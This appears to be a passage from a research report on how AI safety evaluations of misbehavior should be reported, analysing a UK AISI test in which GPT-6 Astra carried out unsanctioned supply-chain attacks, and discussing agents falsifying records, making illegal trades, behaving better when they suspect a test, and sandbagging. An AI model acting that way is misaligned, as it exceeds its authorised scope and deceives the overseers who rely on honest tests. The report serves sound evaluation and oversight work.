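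The table's ratings for *STREAM (ChemBio)* are based on its full criteria. Its one-page summary calls only for "sufficient detail" about elicitation, which on its own would be rated Gen for prompts, sampling and scaffold. Temperature is rated Rec because a report can earn full credit without stating it. Under the stricter wording in STREAM's main text, it would be Req, which would extend STREAM's lead over the other standards.

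The NeurIPS checklist's question about "all the training details" doesn't fit a test of another company's model, so the checklist's Gen marks come from its broad expectation that authors disclose what others need to reproduce their main experiments.

Free-text boxes don't count as coverage. A tester could put the temperature in the footnotes of an EvalCard, or the state of the safeguards in the "additional details" of an Every Eval Ever record, but without a dedicated field they might not think to. Eval Factsheets get a dash for model version because they describe a test rather than a particular run of it.

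The Gen marks for the NIST draft are minimums. Its practice of sharing evaluation details covers every setting in broad terms, but its more detailed guidance may name some settings specifically.

Reuel and colleagues' paper on Evaluation Cards compares many of the same standards by whether each provides a reporting framework, a format for test data and information about benchmarks, among other things. Model cards, EvalCards, Eval Factsheets, Audit Cards and STREAM all get the same mark for partly providing a reporting framework, and only Evaluation Cards get full marks in every category. The comparison is useful for someone building a database, but it doesn't show which fields each standard contains. For example, STREAM requires developers to describe their safeguards, while an EvalCard has no field for them.

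### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

A real misbehavior rate shows how much these gaps matter. On September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that the real target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

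*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each model worked on a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a list of systems it was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. A model misbehaved if it tried to put malicious code into an open-source project outside the exercise. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real software was at risk.

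The table lists what the report discloses in its text.

| Field | What AISI gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The models' names | The exact release, and whether the tested Astra was identical to the public one |
| Sampling settings | Nothing | Temperature and top-p |
| Reasoning effort and token limit | Maximum effort; up to 200 turns | The token limit |
| Prompts | Full opening messages for five randomly chosen runs; the standard reply to the model's questions | The other scenarios |
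| Scaffold and tools | Tool names and descriptions in the five examples; an internal version of Petri, a testing tool | The internal version itself |
| Safeguards | Cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity, were off | Rates with the classifiers on |
| Test environment | Claude Opus 5 simulated most of it, with several measures to improve realism | The simulator's full instructions |
| Items and runs | 100 scenarios in groups of 10 and 90; five runs of each | The count behind the headline rate; the number of runs for GPT-5.5 |
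| Grader | Model graders, with human review; researchers classified the stages of each attack afterwards | The graders' names, instructions and error rates |
| Threshold rule | Nothing | All four parts |

This report is fairly open. The five opening messages are especially useful because AISI chose them at random, so readers can judge a typical scenario. AISI also explains that many runs began with a long summary of earlier work, to simulate an agent that had been working for hours.

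The count behind the headline rate of 29.2% is harder to work out because two counts fit it. If the rate covers all 100 scenarios, with five runs each, it is 146 out of 500. But AISI had separated out 10 scenarios because Astra misbehaved most often in them during early tests. If the rate covers only the other 90, it could be 131 out of 449, with one of the 450 runs having failed. Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs of the 10 separated scenarios, so if the headline rate includes them, the rate for the other 90 is only about 26.7%.

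### Reading the report against a 5% limit

Under a rule requiring 95% confidence that a model completes such attacks in less than 5% of runs, Astra would clearly fail in the configuration that AISI tested. If the 500 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its completion rate would be about 25% to 33%. Even if all five runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, leaving only 100 independent results, the interval would be about 21% to 39%.

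Grader errors are unlikely to change this. For Astra's true rate to be 5%, the graders would have to wrongly flag about a quarter of the clean runs, and human reviewers would probably have noticed.

The 6.3% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is much more fragile. With 500 independent runs, the interval would be about 4.5% to 8.8%, and a within-item correlation of 0.5 would widen it to about 3.5% to 11%. Sol fails because its developer would have to prove that the rate was below 5%, but the data don't show that it is above 5% either. A grader that wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean runs could turn a true rate of 5% into a reported 6.3%.

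GPT-5.5's score of zero might not be a pass, because AISI tested it on a smaller set of scenarios. Ruling out a 5% rate takes at least 59 clean, independent runs, so ten scenarios with five runs each would not be enough.

These results are for models without their cyber classifiers. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behavior, but they didn't measure how much. To reduce Astra's rate from 29.2% to 5%, the classifiers would have to stop about 83% of the attacks it completed without them. Astra would fail if the limit applied to the model itself, but the report doesn't show whether it would pass if the limit applied to the product that customers use.

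The instructions matter just as much. In a second test on the 10 hand-picked scenarios, AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the prompt. Astra then completed the attack in 4 of 49 runs, or 8%, down from 52%. If the sentence had the same proportional effect on the headline rate, 29.2% would become 4.6%, just under the 5% limit. Nobody has measured that, and the interval for 4 in 49 is wide (about 3% to 19%), but a single sentence in the prompt could decide whether Astra's estimated rate is above or below the limit.

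The title of Help Net Security's article and the 29.2% figure could easily mislead a reader who saw nothing else. The phrase "despite being told not to" better fits the test with the added sentence, because the main test's instructions listed the networks the model could attack without explicitly ruling out others. The article's text does distinguish the two tests.

### Recomputing and rerunning

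With complete transcripts, an outsider could check much more. AISI's 29.2% counts only runs in which Astra tried to deliver malicious code. Elsewhere the report also uses "attacked" for creating a fake identity or trying to influence a human reviewer. Some runs ended at those earlier stages, partly because they ran out of budget, so a broader definition of misbehavior would give a higher rate from the same transcripts. An outsider could calculate both rates and group the runs by scenario to get a proper interval.

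Readers with the transcripts could also look at runs where Astra seemed to realize that the environment was fake. Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation and sometimes imagined them, such as when it claimed that a 64-character string had 63 characters. It sometimes used the possibility of a simulation to justify an attack. Readers could check whether the rate was lower when Astra treated its targets as real, although its stated reasons may not have caused its behavior.

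The simulator also occasionally went back to an earlier point in a run and tried something else, usually to fix its own mistakes. A single run may therefore have given the model more than one chance to misbehave. None of the standards calls for testers to report how often this happened.

Few people could rerun the test, because it requires the remaining scenarios, AISI's internal version of Petri, and access to Astra with its classifiers off. OpenAI could do it, and so could another institute with the same access. Anyone else could build a similar test from the published version of Petri and the five examples. However, the environment would behave differently if another model simulated it, so a different rate wouldn't necessarily mean that AISI had made a mistake.

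### What each standard would have added

Model cards would have added little. Their "factors" section might have prompted AISI to explain why it tested only one level of reasoning effort, but the report could have met the standard without stating a temperature. REFORMS would have been more useful, because its items include a script that reproduces every result and a statement of which population the result describes. The NeurIPS checklist would have led AISI to explain which source of variation its error bars captured, or to justify omitting error bars. All three are too general to serve as a threshold check.

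Replacing the report with an EvalCard would have left out even more, since Astra's result would have become a single row with the name of the test and 29.2%. An Eval Factsheet would have added the temperature, the graders' names and instructions, and their agreement with people, which are some of the most important missing details. A factsheet is probably the best format for describing this test to others who want to use it.

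An Audit Card would have recorded how long AISI had to test, what access OpenAI gave it, and whether OpenAI could comment on the results before publication. Readers should know these things about any outside test, but they can't calculate a rate from them, so an Audit Card should accompany a technical report rather than replace it.

Every Eval Ever would have helped most with recomputing, because a reader could use its optional file of runs to count the attacks and group them by scenario. But AISI could have submitted a valid record without that file or any settings, and there is no standard field for the classifiers. Evaluation Cards would then have displayed the record and flagged the missing settings, but would have been less help in supplying them.

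Under STREAM, AISI would have had to say whether it tested the released version of Astra, how its graders worked, and whether anyone had compared their grades with human grades. It would also have given a measure of uncertainty and stated what results would have changed its conclusion. STREAM was written for chemical and biological tests, though *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes extending it to cybersecurity as relatively straightforward.

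The NIST draft would have encouraged AISI to report the sampling settings, analyze the results statistically and share transcripts. But AISI could have followed most of the draft and still left out the temperature. The Network's document would probably have changed the records AISI kept more than what it published. Its advice on external validity is only general, that the test should reflect real use as far as is practical.

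### The nearest standard and the best combination

STREAM is the best single standard for checking a misbehavior rate. It is the only one that requires testers to report the safeguards, the grader and the relationship between the tested and released versions, and the only one that connects results to a limit. Its main weaknesses are that it makes reporting the temperature and token limit optional and doesn't require testers to publish transcripts.

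Every Eval Ever is strong in those places. A reader could recompute almost any misbehavior rate from a report that met all of STREAM's criteria and included a complete Every Eval Ever configuration block and the file of individual runs. The tester would have to fill in the optional fields and add the grader's true and false positive rates, because STREAM's criteria only cover whether someone compared a model grader with people or other graders. To let others rerun the evaluation, the tester would also have to release the scenarios and the software, including any instructions for a simulator like AISI's.

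Even this combination wouldn't supply a threshold rule. STREAM covers only the limit. PREP-Eval, the protocol for planning a test in advance, adds how much uncertainty the testers will accept. Neither covers which configurations the limit applies to or how to combine their rates, and these choices could decide the result for Astra. A usable rule might require a rate below 5%, at 95% confidence, in every configuration available to customers, with the classifiers on and the standard instructions in place.

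AISI can't be blamed for not following such a rule, since it set out to measure the behavior, not to decide whether OpenAI could release the model. The developer or a regulator would normally write the rule, but a reporting standard could easily require testers to quote the rule that applies to a result or state that there isn't one.

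## Whether fields should be compulsory and what may be withheld

Some standards deliberately make certain fields optional, as Every Eval Ever does with temperature. Testers also withhold some details because publishing them could help an attacker or ruin the test. A reader sees the same blank field in either case, but the remedies differ.

### Why one missing field matters

Suppose a threshold check needs ten pieces of information, and developers report each of them 90% of the time. If the omissions are independent, only 35% of reports will contain all ten, so most reports would be impossible to check even though developers were fairly thorough.

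What developers omit probably depends on their results. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, made far fewer illegal trades at temperature 0 than at 0.6. A developer who knew this about its own model could publish the lower rate and leave out the temperature. If the field were compulsory, the developer would have to report the temperature or lie about it, and lying is much riskier than leaving the field blank.

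The best argument against compulsory fields is that most developers publish safety results voluntarily, so a rule that rejects incomplete reports could leave the public with fewer reports. A misbehavior rate of 30% is still a useful warning even if the report omits the token limit. Readers can also count a blank field against the developer. If the developer has to prove that the misbehavior rate is below a set threshold, a report that omits the sampling temperature hasn't proved it. Counting blanks this way would remove much of the incentive to hide details, but only if readers notice the blanks, and people who see the rate quoted in a news story won't.

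Critics also worry about the amount of work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that many criteria took only a few sentences to answer, but this estimate comes from sample answers its own designers wrote. The work also varies a lot between fields. Copying a temperature from a log takes almost no effort, but having people label 2,000 clean transcripts to measure a grader's false positive rate could take weeks.

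A compulsory question can also get an uninformative answer. To prevent this, STREAM replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

Finally, compulsory fields can become outdated. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* replaced a version that was 15 years old, and AI testing changes too quickly for updates that infrequent. For example, if a company stopped letting testers set the temperature, the testers would need to be able to answer "set by the provider, value unknown", which is more informative than a blank.

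### Evidence from medical journals

Medical journals have required or encouraged reporting checklists for decades, so researchers have been able to study whether the checklists work. The largest body of evidence is about CONSORT, the standard for reports of randomized trials. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and examined 27 outcomes: the 22 checklist items of the time, four details about blinding, and a total score.

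Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of the 27 outcomes, and five of these differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. For example, trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to include a proper explanation of how upcoming treatment assignments were hidden from the people enrolling patients (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61), and 1.61 times as likely to include an explanation of the sample size.

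The CONSORT item most like a test configuration is precise details of the treatment. Journal endorsement of CONSORT made no difference to how often authors reported these details, perhaps because most already did.

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomized experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have more careful editors or attract better authors, and the CONSORT 2025 statement concedes that nobody can prove a causal effect. Three of the review's five authors also led the CONSORT group, and a fourth worked for it. Perhaps most importantly, "endorsement" could mean anything from a sentence in the instructions to authors to a compulsory form, and the review couldn't measure whether editors enforced it.

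The evidence from animal research is less encouraging. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* looked at papers on anesthesia, pain relief and animal welfare five years after the publication of ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal experiments. Papers in journals that supported the guideline did not have significantly more fully reported items than papers in journals that didn't.

### A compulsory form that nobody checks

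Randomized experiments give better evidence about what journals should do. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to PLOS ONE. For half of them, authors received an email saying they had to complete the ARRIVE checklist before their manuscript could advance. However, nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and manuscripts advanced anyway if their authors ignored two requests.

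The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and none of them met all 38 parts of the guideline. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts if its authors had received the request and 36.8% if they hadn't. The request also increased the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

Reporting clearly improved on only one of the 38 items, the animals' living conditions, such as food, lighting and temperature. The share of papers that described them rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. These are simple facts that researchers can look up, much like the sampling settings of a language model. One item is thin evidence, but it suggests that a form may help researchers most with details they already have.

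Checklists can also be wrong. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined 12 trials from journals that required a completed CONSORT checklist. Six trials used the wrong version. Of the other six, only one had a checklist that fully matched the published paper on six core items. The sample is tiny, but the journals published all of these checklists uncorrected.

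Two low-effort attempts to improve reporting have had little effect. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items. In published trial results, authors reported 69.3% of these items adequately when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they hadn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second experiment, on trial protocols, the corresponding figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes an experiment in more than 40 journals with a checklist customized for each trial. The checklist made no overall difference, possibly because the combined list was too long.

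Checking by an expert worked better. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomly chose half of 24 manuscripts at the journal BMJ Open for an extra check. A researcher who knew CONSORT well compared the text with eight core items, then sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing. After revision, the checked manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the other group. Adjusted for the quality of the original manuscripts, the gain was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58).

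This experiment was small, with one expert at one journal, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for six rejected manuscripts. But it is the only one of these experiments in which somebody reliably compared the form with the paper, and the only one with a clear overall improvement. The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

### Applying this to safety tests

Some of that checking would be much less work for an AI evaluation. A medical editor has to read a paragraph and judge whether it explains the random assignment properly, while a program can check whether a temperature field contains a number and, with access to the logs, whether that number is correct. People would still have to judge the fields that require a written explanation, such as how the test scenarios compare with real use.

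Compulsory fields would be harder to enforce in system cards than in journal papers. A journal can refuse to publish an incomplete paper, but AI companies publish system cards on their own websites. A conference or a public database can reject an incomplete report, but the company can still publish it elsewhere. Only a regulator, or a customer with enough influence, could make a company fill in a field.

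The medical evidence may also understate the need for compulsory fields, because it comes mostly from authors with less money at stake. Companies sponsored only 12 of the 243 trials in the first experiment by Speich and colleagues. Most omissions by academic authors are probably due to carelessness or confusion, but a company reporting on its own red line could lose a product launch if it discloses the wrong setting.

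A sensible compromise is to let developers publish any partial record, but require certain fields if they claim that a model meets a red line. They would have to report the model version, sampling settings, token limit, safeguards, counts for each configuration, the grader's error rates and the threshold rule. Someone independent would check these against the logs. At 87 minutes each, checking 100 tests would take about 145 hours, but few of a developer's tests are likely to support a red-line claim.

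An experiment could settle much of this dispute. A conference or database could randomly assign submissions to one of three rules: optional fields with visible gaps, compulsory fields that software checks for completeness, or compulsory fields that a person compares with the logs. The main outcome would be the share of all submitted results that an outsider could check against a threshold. Every submission should count, even if it is later withdrawn, because a strict rule could otherwise look successful merely by driving away incomplete reports. No one appears to have tried this with AI evaluations.

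### Reasons to keep details private

Some information should stay private even if the fields are compulsory, most clearly when it could be misused. ISED, the Canadian department, gives the example of test questions with detailed answers about making weapons. Publishing a working jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, would also give attackers instructions.

Another reason to withhold test items is contamination, which happens when published items end up in the training data of later models. According to ISED, withholding a few items isn't enough to prevent this, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar practice material. ISED suggests that testers would have to withhold a large proportion of a test, and describes the right amount as an open question.

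A model may also recognize a published test and behave better during it than in actual use, which is one possible reason some models always refused the illegal trade. For misbehavior tests, contamination and recognition are more serious problems than misuse, because a scenario about a dishonest bookkeeper contains little that a criminal couldn't think of.

These reasons apply to some configuration fields much more than others:

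| Field | Could it help an attacker? | Could it spoil the test? | What a tester can usually publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Rarely, unless it points to an unfixed weakness | No | The exact release |
| Sampling settings | Hardly | No | All values |
| Reasoning effort and token limit | Hardly | No | All values |
| Prompts | Yes, if they contain a jailbreak or dangerous knowledge | Yes | The product's system prompt; a random sample of task prompts |
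| Scaffold and tools | Yes, if they improve dangerous abilities | Sometimes, if unusual tool names identify the test | The name and version of a public scaffold; a description of a private one |
| Safeguards | On or off, no; ways around them, yes | No | Which were on; how often they blocked a run |
| Test environment | Sometimes | Yes | A description and some examples |
| Items and runs | No | No | All counts, by configuration |
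| Grader | Rarely | Yes, if developers train models to satisfy it | Its error rates and the counts behind them |

Withholding the sampling temperature does almost nothing for security, because an attacker with access to the model can try eleven temperatures in an afternoon. It does hurt readers who lack the test scenarios, since they can't find out how the rate changes with temperature. Run counts reveal even less about how to misuse a model. If a developer withholds either of these, readers should suspect carelessness or embarrassment before they assume the reason is security.

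It is hard to decide which prompts to withhold. ISED advises evaluators to share prompts but withhold test items. In a misbehavior test, the user prompt often is the test item, so an evaluator can't fully follow both pieces of advice. Publishing the standing instructions and a random sample of the items is a reasonable compromise, and AISI did something similar in its test of GPT-6 Astra.

The grader's instructions can also be sensitive. In the startup fraud scenario, only changes to records counted, so a developer who trained a model against the grader's instructions might teach it to mislead investors without changing the records. Publishing the grader's error rates doesn't create this problem.

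### Attestation under STREAM

Under STREAM, developers can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. The report must confirm that the developer shared the specific information, and the independent party provides a statement about it, called an attestation. Developers can also do this for details that STREAM doesn't identify as sensitive, if they reasonably believe publishing them would be against the public interest.

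The public can still read the counts, the interval and the state of the safeguards, and compare the rate with a threshold. Only the independent party can recompute the results and rerun the evaluation, and only if it receives the logs, the test items and access to the model. STREAM doesn't require that it receive all three, so an institute could honestly attest that it had received a description of the prompts without having counted any runs.

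An attestation would be much more useful if the institute listed what it had done. For the office agent, the institute might state that it received all 300 transcripts, counted three falsifications, confirmed that the settings matched the released product, and reran ten of the 30 scenarios. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but they would know what it claimed to have done.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

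The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reflects discussions among AI companies that belong to the Forum, an industry body. It sorts information from biological tests into three tiers:

- **Public.** This includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, example tasks, the statistical analysis, the main findings and the limitations. For public benchmarks, it also includes the full methods and results.
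- **Trusted networks.** Government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers can also see detailed threat models, in-depth methods and details of model enhancements such as scaffolding and fine-tuning.
- **Private.** Only those with a direct need, such as the developer or a national security agency, can see specific vulnerabilities and private datasets. The training data used to improve a model's performance on a biological benchmark is also in this tier.

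The public therefore gets a score but may not be able to tell whether the tested system resembles the released one, because scaffold details are in the second tier. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted those details to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement. The Forum suggests publishing something less specific, such as the number of hours spent on enhancements. That helps readers judge the testers' effort, but not whether the two systems' configurations match.

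When a test is private, recomputing the results and rerunning the test are left to people in the two restricted tiers. If the dataset itself is private, members of the trusted network may not be able to do either. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark if they have access to the model and the enhancements didn't affect the result.

The tiers can also change with the result. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than its overall risk level. This is sensible when the details would help someone make a weapon, but it would be a bad rule for misbehavior. The Forum gives a model's propensity to output hazardous information as an example of a vulnerability, so researchers could withhold a high misbehavior rate until the developer fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, was over. Readers would then see detailed reports mainly for the models that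 passed.

Some experts cited by the Forum argue for more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The same argument applies when a developer claims that a misbehavior rate is below a red line. In both cases, the developer is asking the public to feel reassured, and publishing the evidence is less dangerous if the claim is true. To prevent selective secrecy, the developer could decide before the test which fields it will publish regardless of the result.

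### The three audiences in the Canadian advice

ISED presumes transparency and distinguishes between three groups: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the system's developers or owners. When a dataset is too dangerous to publish, evaluators should still explain how they created and validated it, and perhaps provide synthetic examples.

The public can do more of the threshold check under ISED's minimum list than under the Forum's tiers, because the list includes the model's settings. Trusted actors can recompute or rerun a sensitive test if the evaluator gives them the material. ISED also wants impartial organizations to keep some test items permanently private and run models on them.

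Developers need the transcripts from a misbehavior test to fix the problem, but they could also train the next model on those exact scenarios. Even without a report, a company that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt the tester sends. Testers should therefore hold back some scenarios for later models and, where possible, get the company to agree not to train on test traffic.

This table compares who can carry out each kind of check when part of a test is sensitive:

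| Arrangement | Reading the report | Recomputing from logs | Rerunning the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The public | The attesting party, if it gets the logs | The attesting party, if it gets the items and the model |
| Frontier Model Forum | The public, but often without the scaffold | Trusted networks, or fewer people if the data is private | The same groups, if they have access to the model |
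| ISED | The public | Trusted actors, if the evaluator shares the logs | Trusted actors, including those that keep unpublished items |

The Canadian advice is the best starting point for a test of falsified records, with a detailed attestation added for anything the tester withholds. The Forum's tiers make more sense for the biological tests they were written for.

### Measuring the harm from publication

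Testers could measure contamination by publishing a random half of their scenarios and keeping the rest private. Suppose a later model falsifies records in 3 of 300 runs on the published half and 24 of 300 on the private half. If every run used a different scenario, chance would almost never produce this gap, so the model probably learned from the published half or recognized it. If each half had only 30 scenarios, each run ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

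A similar experiment could test the argument about misuse. Two groups of security researchers would try to make a model misbehave, and only one would receive the information in the disputed field. The developer would have a good reason to withhold that information if it saved that group weeks of work, as the scaffold's details might, but not if it saved only ten minutes, as the sampling temperature might.

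Attestation needs testing too. An auditor could give several institutes the same logs with deliberate mistakes, such as missing runs or a temperature that doesn't match the report, and see how many mistakes each institute finds.

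## Whether rules for capability tests can serve for misbehavior

Most detailed rules for reporting AI tests were written for tests of what a model can do. STREAM covers tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves out propensity evaluations. Someone who measures how often an AI agent doing office work falsifies records has to use rules written for another purpose, and people disagree about whether a few additions to those rules would be enough or such tests need a separate standard.

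### The case for one standard

All nine configuration fields can affect the results of both capability and misbehavior tests. Reasoning effort changed GLM-5.1's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and temperature changed DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trades. Both kinds of test also need counts, intervals and information about the grader, and the same software logs both. A developer is also more likely to fill in one form than two.

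The NIST draft concentrates on capabilities but notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by researchers at Princeton. The researchers want NIST to widen the draft rather than write a second one. The Box Commons, by contrast, asked NIST to treat behavioral safety as a separate kind of evaluation.

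It can also be hard to tell which kind of failure a test has found. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Princeton comment, tested customer service agents that could issue refunds and change bookings. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent that does this may be bad at arithmetic, or it may be ignoring a rule it understands. If capability and misbehavior had separate reporting standards, the tester would have to choose a form before knowing which kind of failure had occurred.

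The argument for a separate standard is that a misbehavior rate is a different kind of quantity from a capability score, so a report can have the same fields filled in correctly for both kinds of test and still mislead readers about misbehavior.

### A maximum and an average

A capability test is meant to find the highest score a model can reach under any configuration that a competent user could set up. Testers can't try every configuration, but the score under any one of them is a lower bound. If a model reliably designs working proteins with one scaffold, it has that capability, even if it fails ten times with worse scaffolds. One strong, well-documented configuration can therefore be enough, provided readers can judge how hard the testers tried to find a better one.

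A misbehavior rate is usually an average of the agent's probability of misbehaving in each combination of configuration and situation, weighted by that combination's share of real use. However well a tester documents a single configuration, testing it covers only some of these combinations, and the test doesn't measure how common each one is in real use.

Suppose an office agent works in three situations, and the tester runs the same number of scenarios for each:

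| Situation | Share of real use | Share of the test | Falsification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bookkeeping | 95% | One third | 0.1% |
| A tight deadline | 4% | One third | 2% |
| A user under investigation | 1% | One third | 30% |
| **Overall rate** | **0.5%** | **10.7%** | |

With a limit of 2%, the agent passes if the weights come from real use and fails if they come from the test. The weights from real use are also uncertain. If 3% of users were under investigation instead of 1%, the overall rate would roughly double, to 1.1%. A reader can't work out any of this unless the report gives the rate for each situation, the weights, and their source.

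A worst-case rule is closer to a capability test because it also takes a maximum. But it must take that maximum only over the situations and settings that the limit covers, or almost any model will fail. In an extreme example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 two different prompts to check a set of multiple-choice questions. The model chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told that it was a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when told to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. The second figure shows that GPT-5.2 can recognize a misaligned answer, which is a capability, but it doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave for a customer.

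### How testers chose the scenarios

The misalignment rate depends on the situations tested, so a report should explain where the scenarios came from and what they represent. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behavior by agents, collected 25 responses from each of ten models in each of 35 scenarios. The misalignment rate was typically highest when a scenario contained both a threat and an opportunity to act on it, and near zero when it contained neither. A tester could therefore produce almost any rate between those extremes by changing the mix of scenarios, even if every configuration field stayed the same.

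Human reviewers can also affect the mix of scenarios in a test. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models from nine providers on machine-written scenarios that people had filtered for realism, appropriate difficulty and fit with the behavior under test. This filtering is good practice, but "appropriate difficulty" could mean that reviewers dropped the scenarios in which models behaved well.

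Suppose a tester drafts 200 scenarios and keeps 40. The agent falsifies records in 10% of runs on those 40 and never does so on the other 160. If each scenario has the same number of runs, the rate is 10% on the published set and 2% on everything the tester tried. Both figures are correct, but only the first exceeds a 5% limit. The report should give the number of scenarios drafted, the number discarded, the reasons for discarding them, and any results from the discarded ones.

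A report should also state how many turns each model faced, because a model that faces more turns has more chances to misbehave. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, many scenarios continue to another turn only if a referee model judges that the tested model has met a certain condition. This saves money when a model resists immediately, but it means that some models face more turns than others.

### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

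Rabanser and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how much agents' results vary between runs. They ran agents five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so that differences between runs would come from sources such as server load and rounding in the hardware. Even so, agents that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* bases its advice on 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs from this project; the published study covers 15 models.

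The study scores the consistency of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages over tasks. A task with the same outcome every time scores 1, and one where half the runs succeed scores 0. The same formula works for misbehavior. Suppose two agents each falsify records in 20% of runs, over 30 scenarios with five runs each. The first does it in every run of six scenarios and never in the others, so its consistency is 1. The second does it once in every scenario, so its consistency is 0.36. The first agent's developer can look for what those six scenarios have in common, a clue that the second agent's developer doesn't have.

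However, the consistency score helps little when misbehavior is rare. If an agent runs ten times on each of 30 scenarios, it might falsify records in 3 of the 300 runs. Its consistency would be 0.97 if all three cases came from one scenario and 0.96 if they came from three different scenarios. A list of counts by scenario would show the difference clearly.

Many models had more trouble with reworded instructions than with broken tools. The researchers made 20% of tool calls and similar operations fail, and most models handled the failures. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. Models varied a lot in how sensitive they were to these, though the newest ones did somewhat better. This fits the results on illegal trades, where rewording the messages had the strongest effect.

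An average over several wordings can hide the worst one, as pooling configurations can, so the report should give both the average and the worst result. The tester should also rerun the worst wording on fresh scenarios and report that result separately, because the first result may partly be bad luck.

This study provides limited evidence about misbehavior, because Rabanser and colleagues measured whether agents completed legitimate tasks and followed the rules while doing so, and explicitly excluded value alignment. An agent that succeeds inconsistently at booking flights might still be perfectly consistent about not lying. The experiments on illegal trades and simulated workplaces provide more direct evidence, and their results agree with this study's.

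### How bad each case was

A capability test can usually treat all wrong answers alike, but instances of misbehavior can differ in severity. Rounding an expense in the company's favor and deleting evidence of a fraud both falsify records, but few people would want the same limit for both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

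Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Their safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average weight of the violations. They leave this score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average and can hide them too. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs (1 − 0.04 × 0.25) and one with high-severity violations in 1% of runs (1 − 0.01 × 1) both score 0.99, though most customers would much prefer the first.

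The simplest solution is to report the number of cases at each level of severity, with the definitions the grader used. Similarly, the Princeton comment asks NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity as well as the average.

A developer could then set a separate limit for each level, but checking the strictest limits would take a very large number of runs. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 independent runs with no severe cases. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target, as Rabanser and colleagues cite it, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which nobody could confirm by counting test flights. For the worst kinds of misbehavior, a report will also need evidence about the safeguards and how they could fail.

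### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a test may deliberately do badly if the test measures capability (sandbagging), or behave unusually well if it measures misbehavior. A capability tester who suspects sandbagging can try further prompts or training until the score rises. But a misbehavior tester cannot assume there is a higher rate to find, because the true rate could be zero.

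The report should say how the testers looked for signs that the agent recognized the test, and give the misbehavior rate for runs with and without those signs. Suppose an agent falsifies records in 9 of 300 runs, or 3%. In 120 of the 300 runs, it remarks that it may be in a test, and it falsifies no records in any of them, so the rate in the other 180 is 5%. If the limit is 4%, whether the estimated rate exceeds it depends on which runs are counted.

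The 5% may not be the true rate in real use. The agent may have made its remarks mostly in scenarios that offered little temptation, and a breakdown by scenario would help reveal this. It may also have suspected a test in other runs without mentioning it. Testers could check for this by asking the model afterwards or examining its internal signals, and they should report which they did.

### A supplement instead of a separate standard

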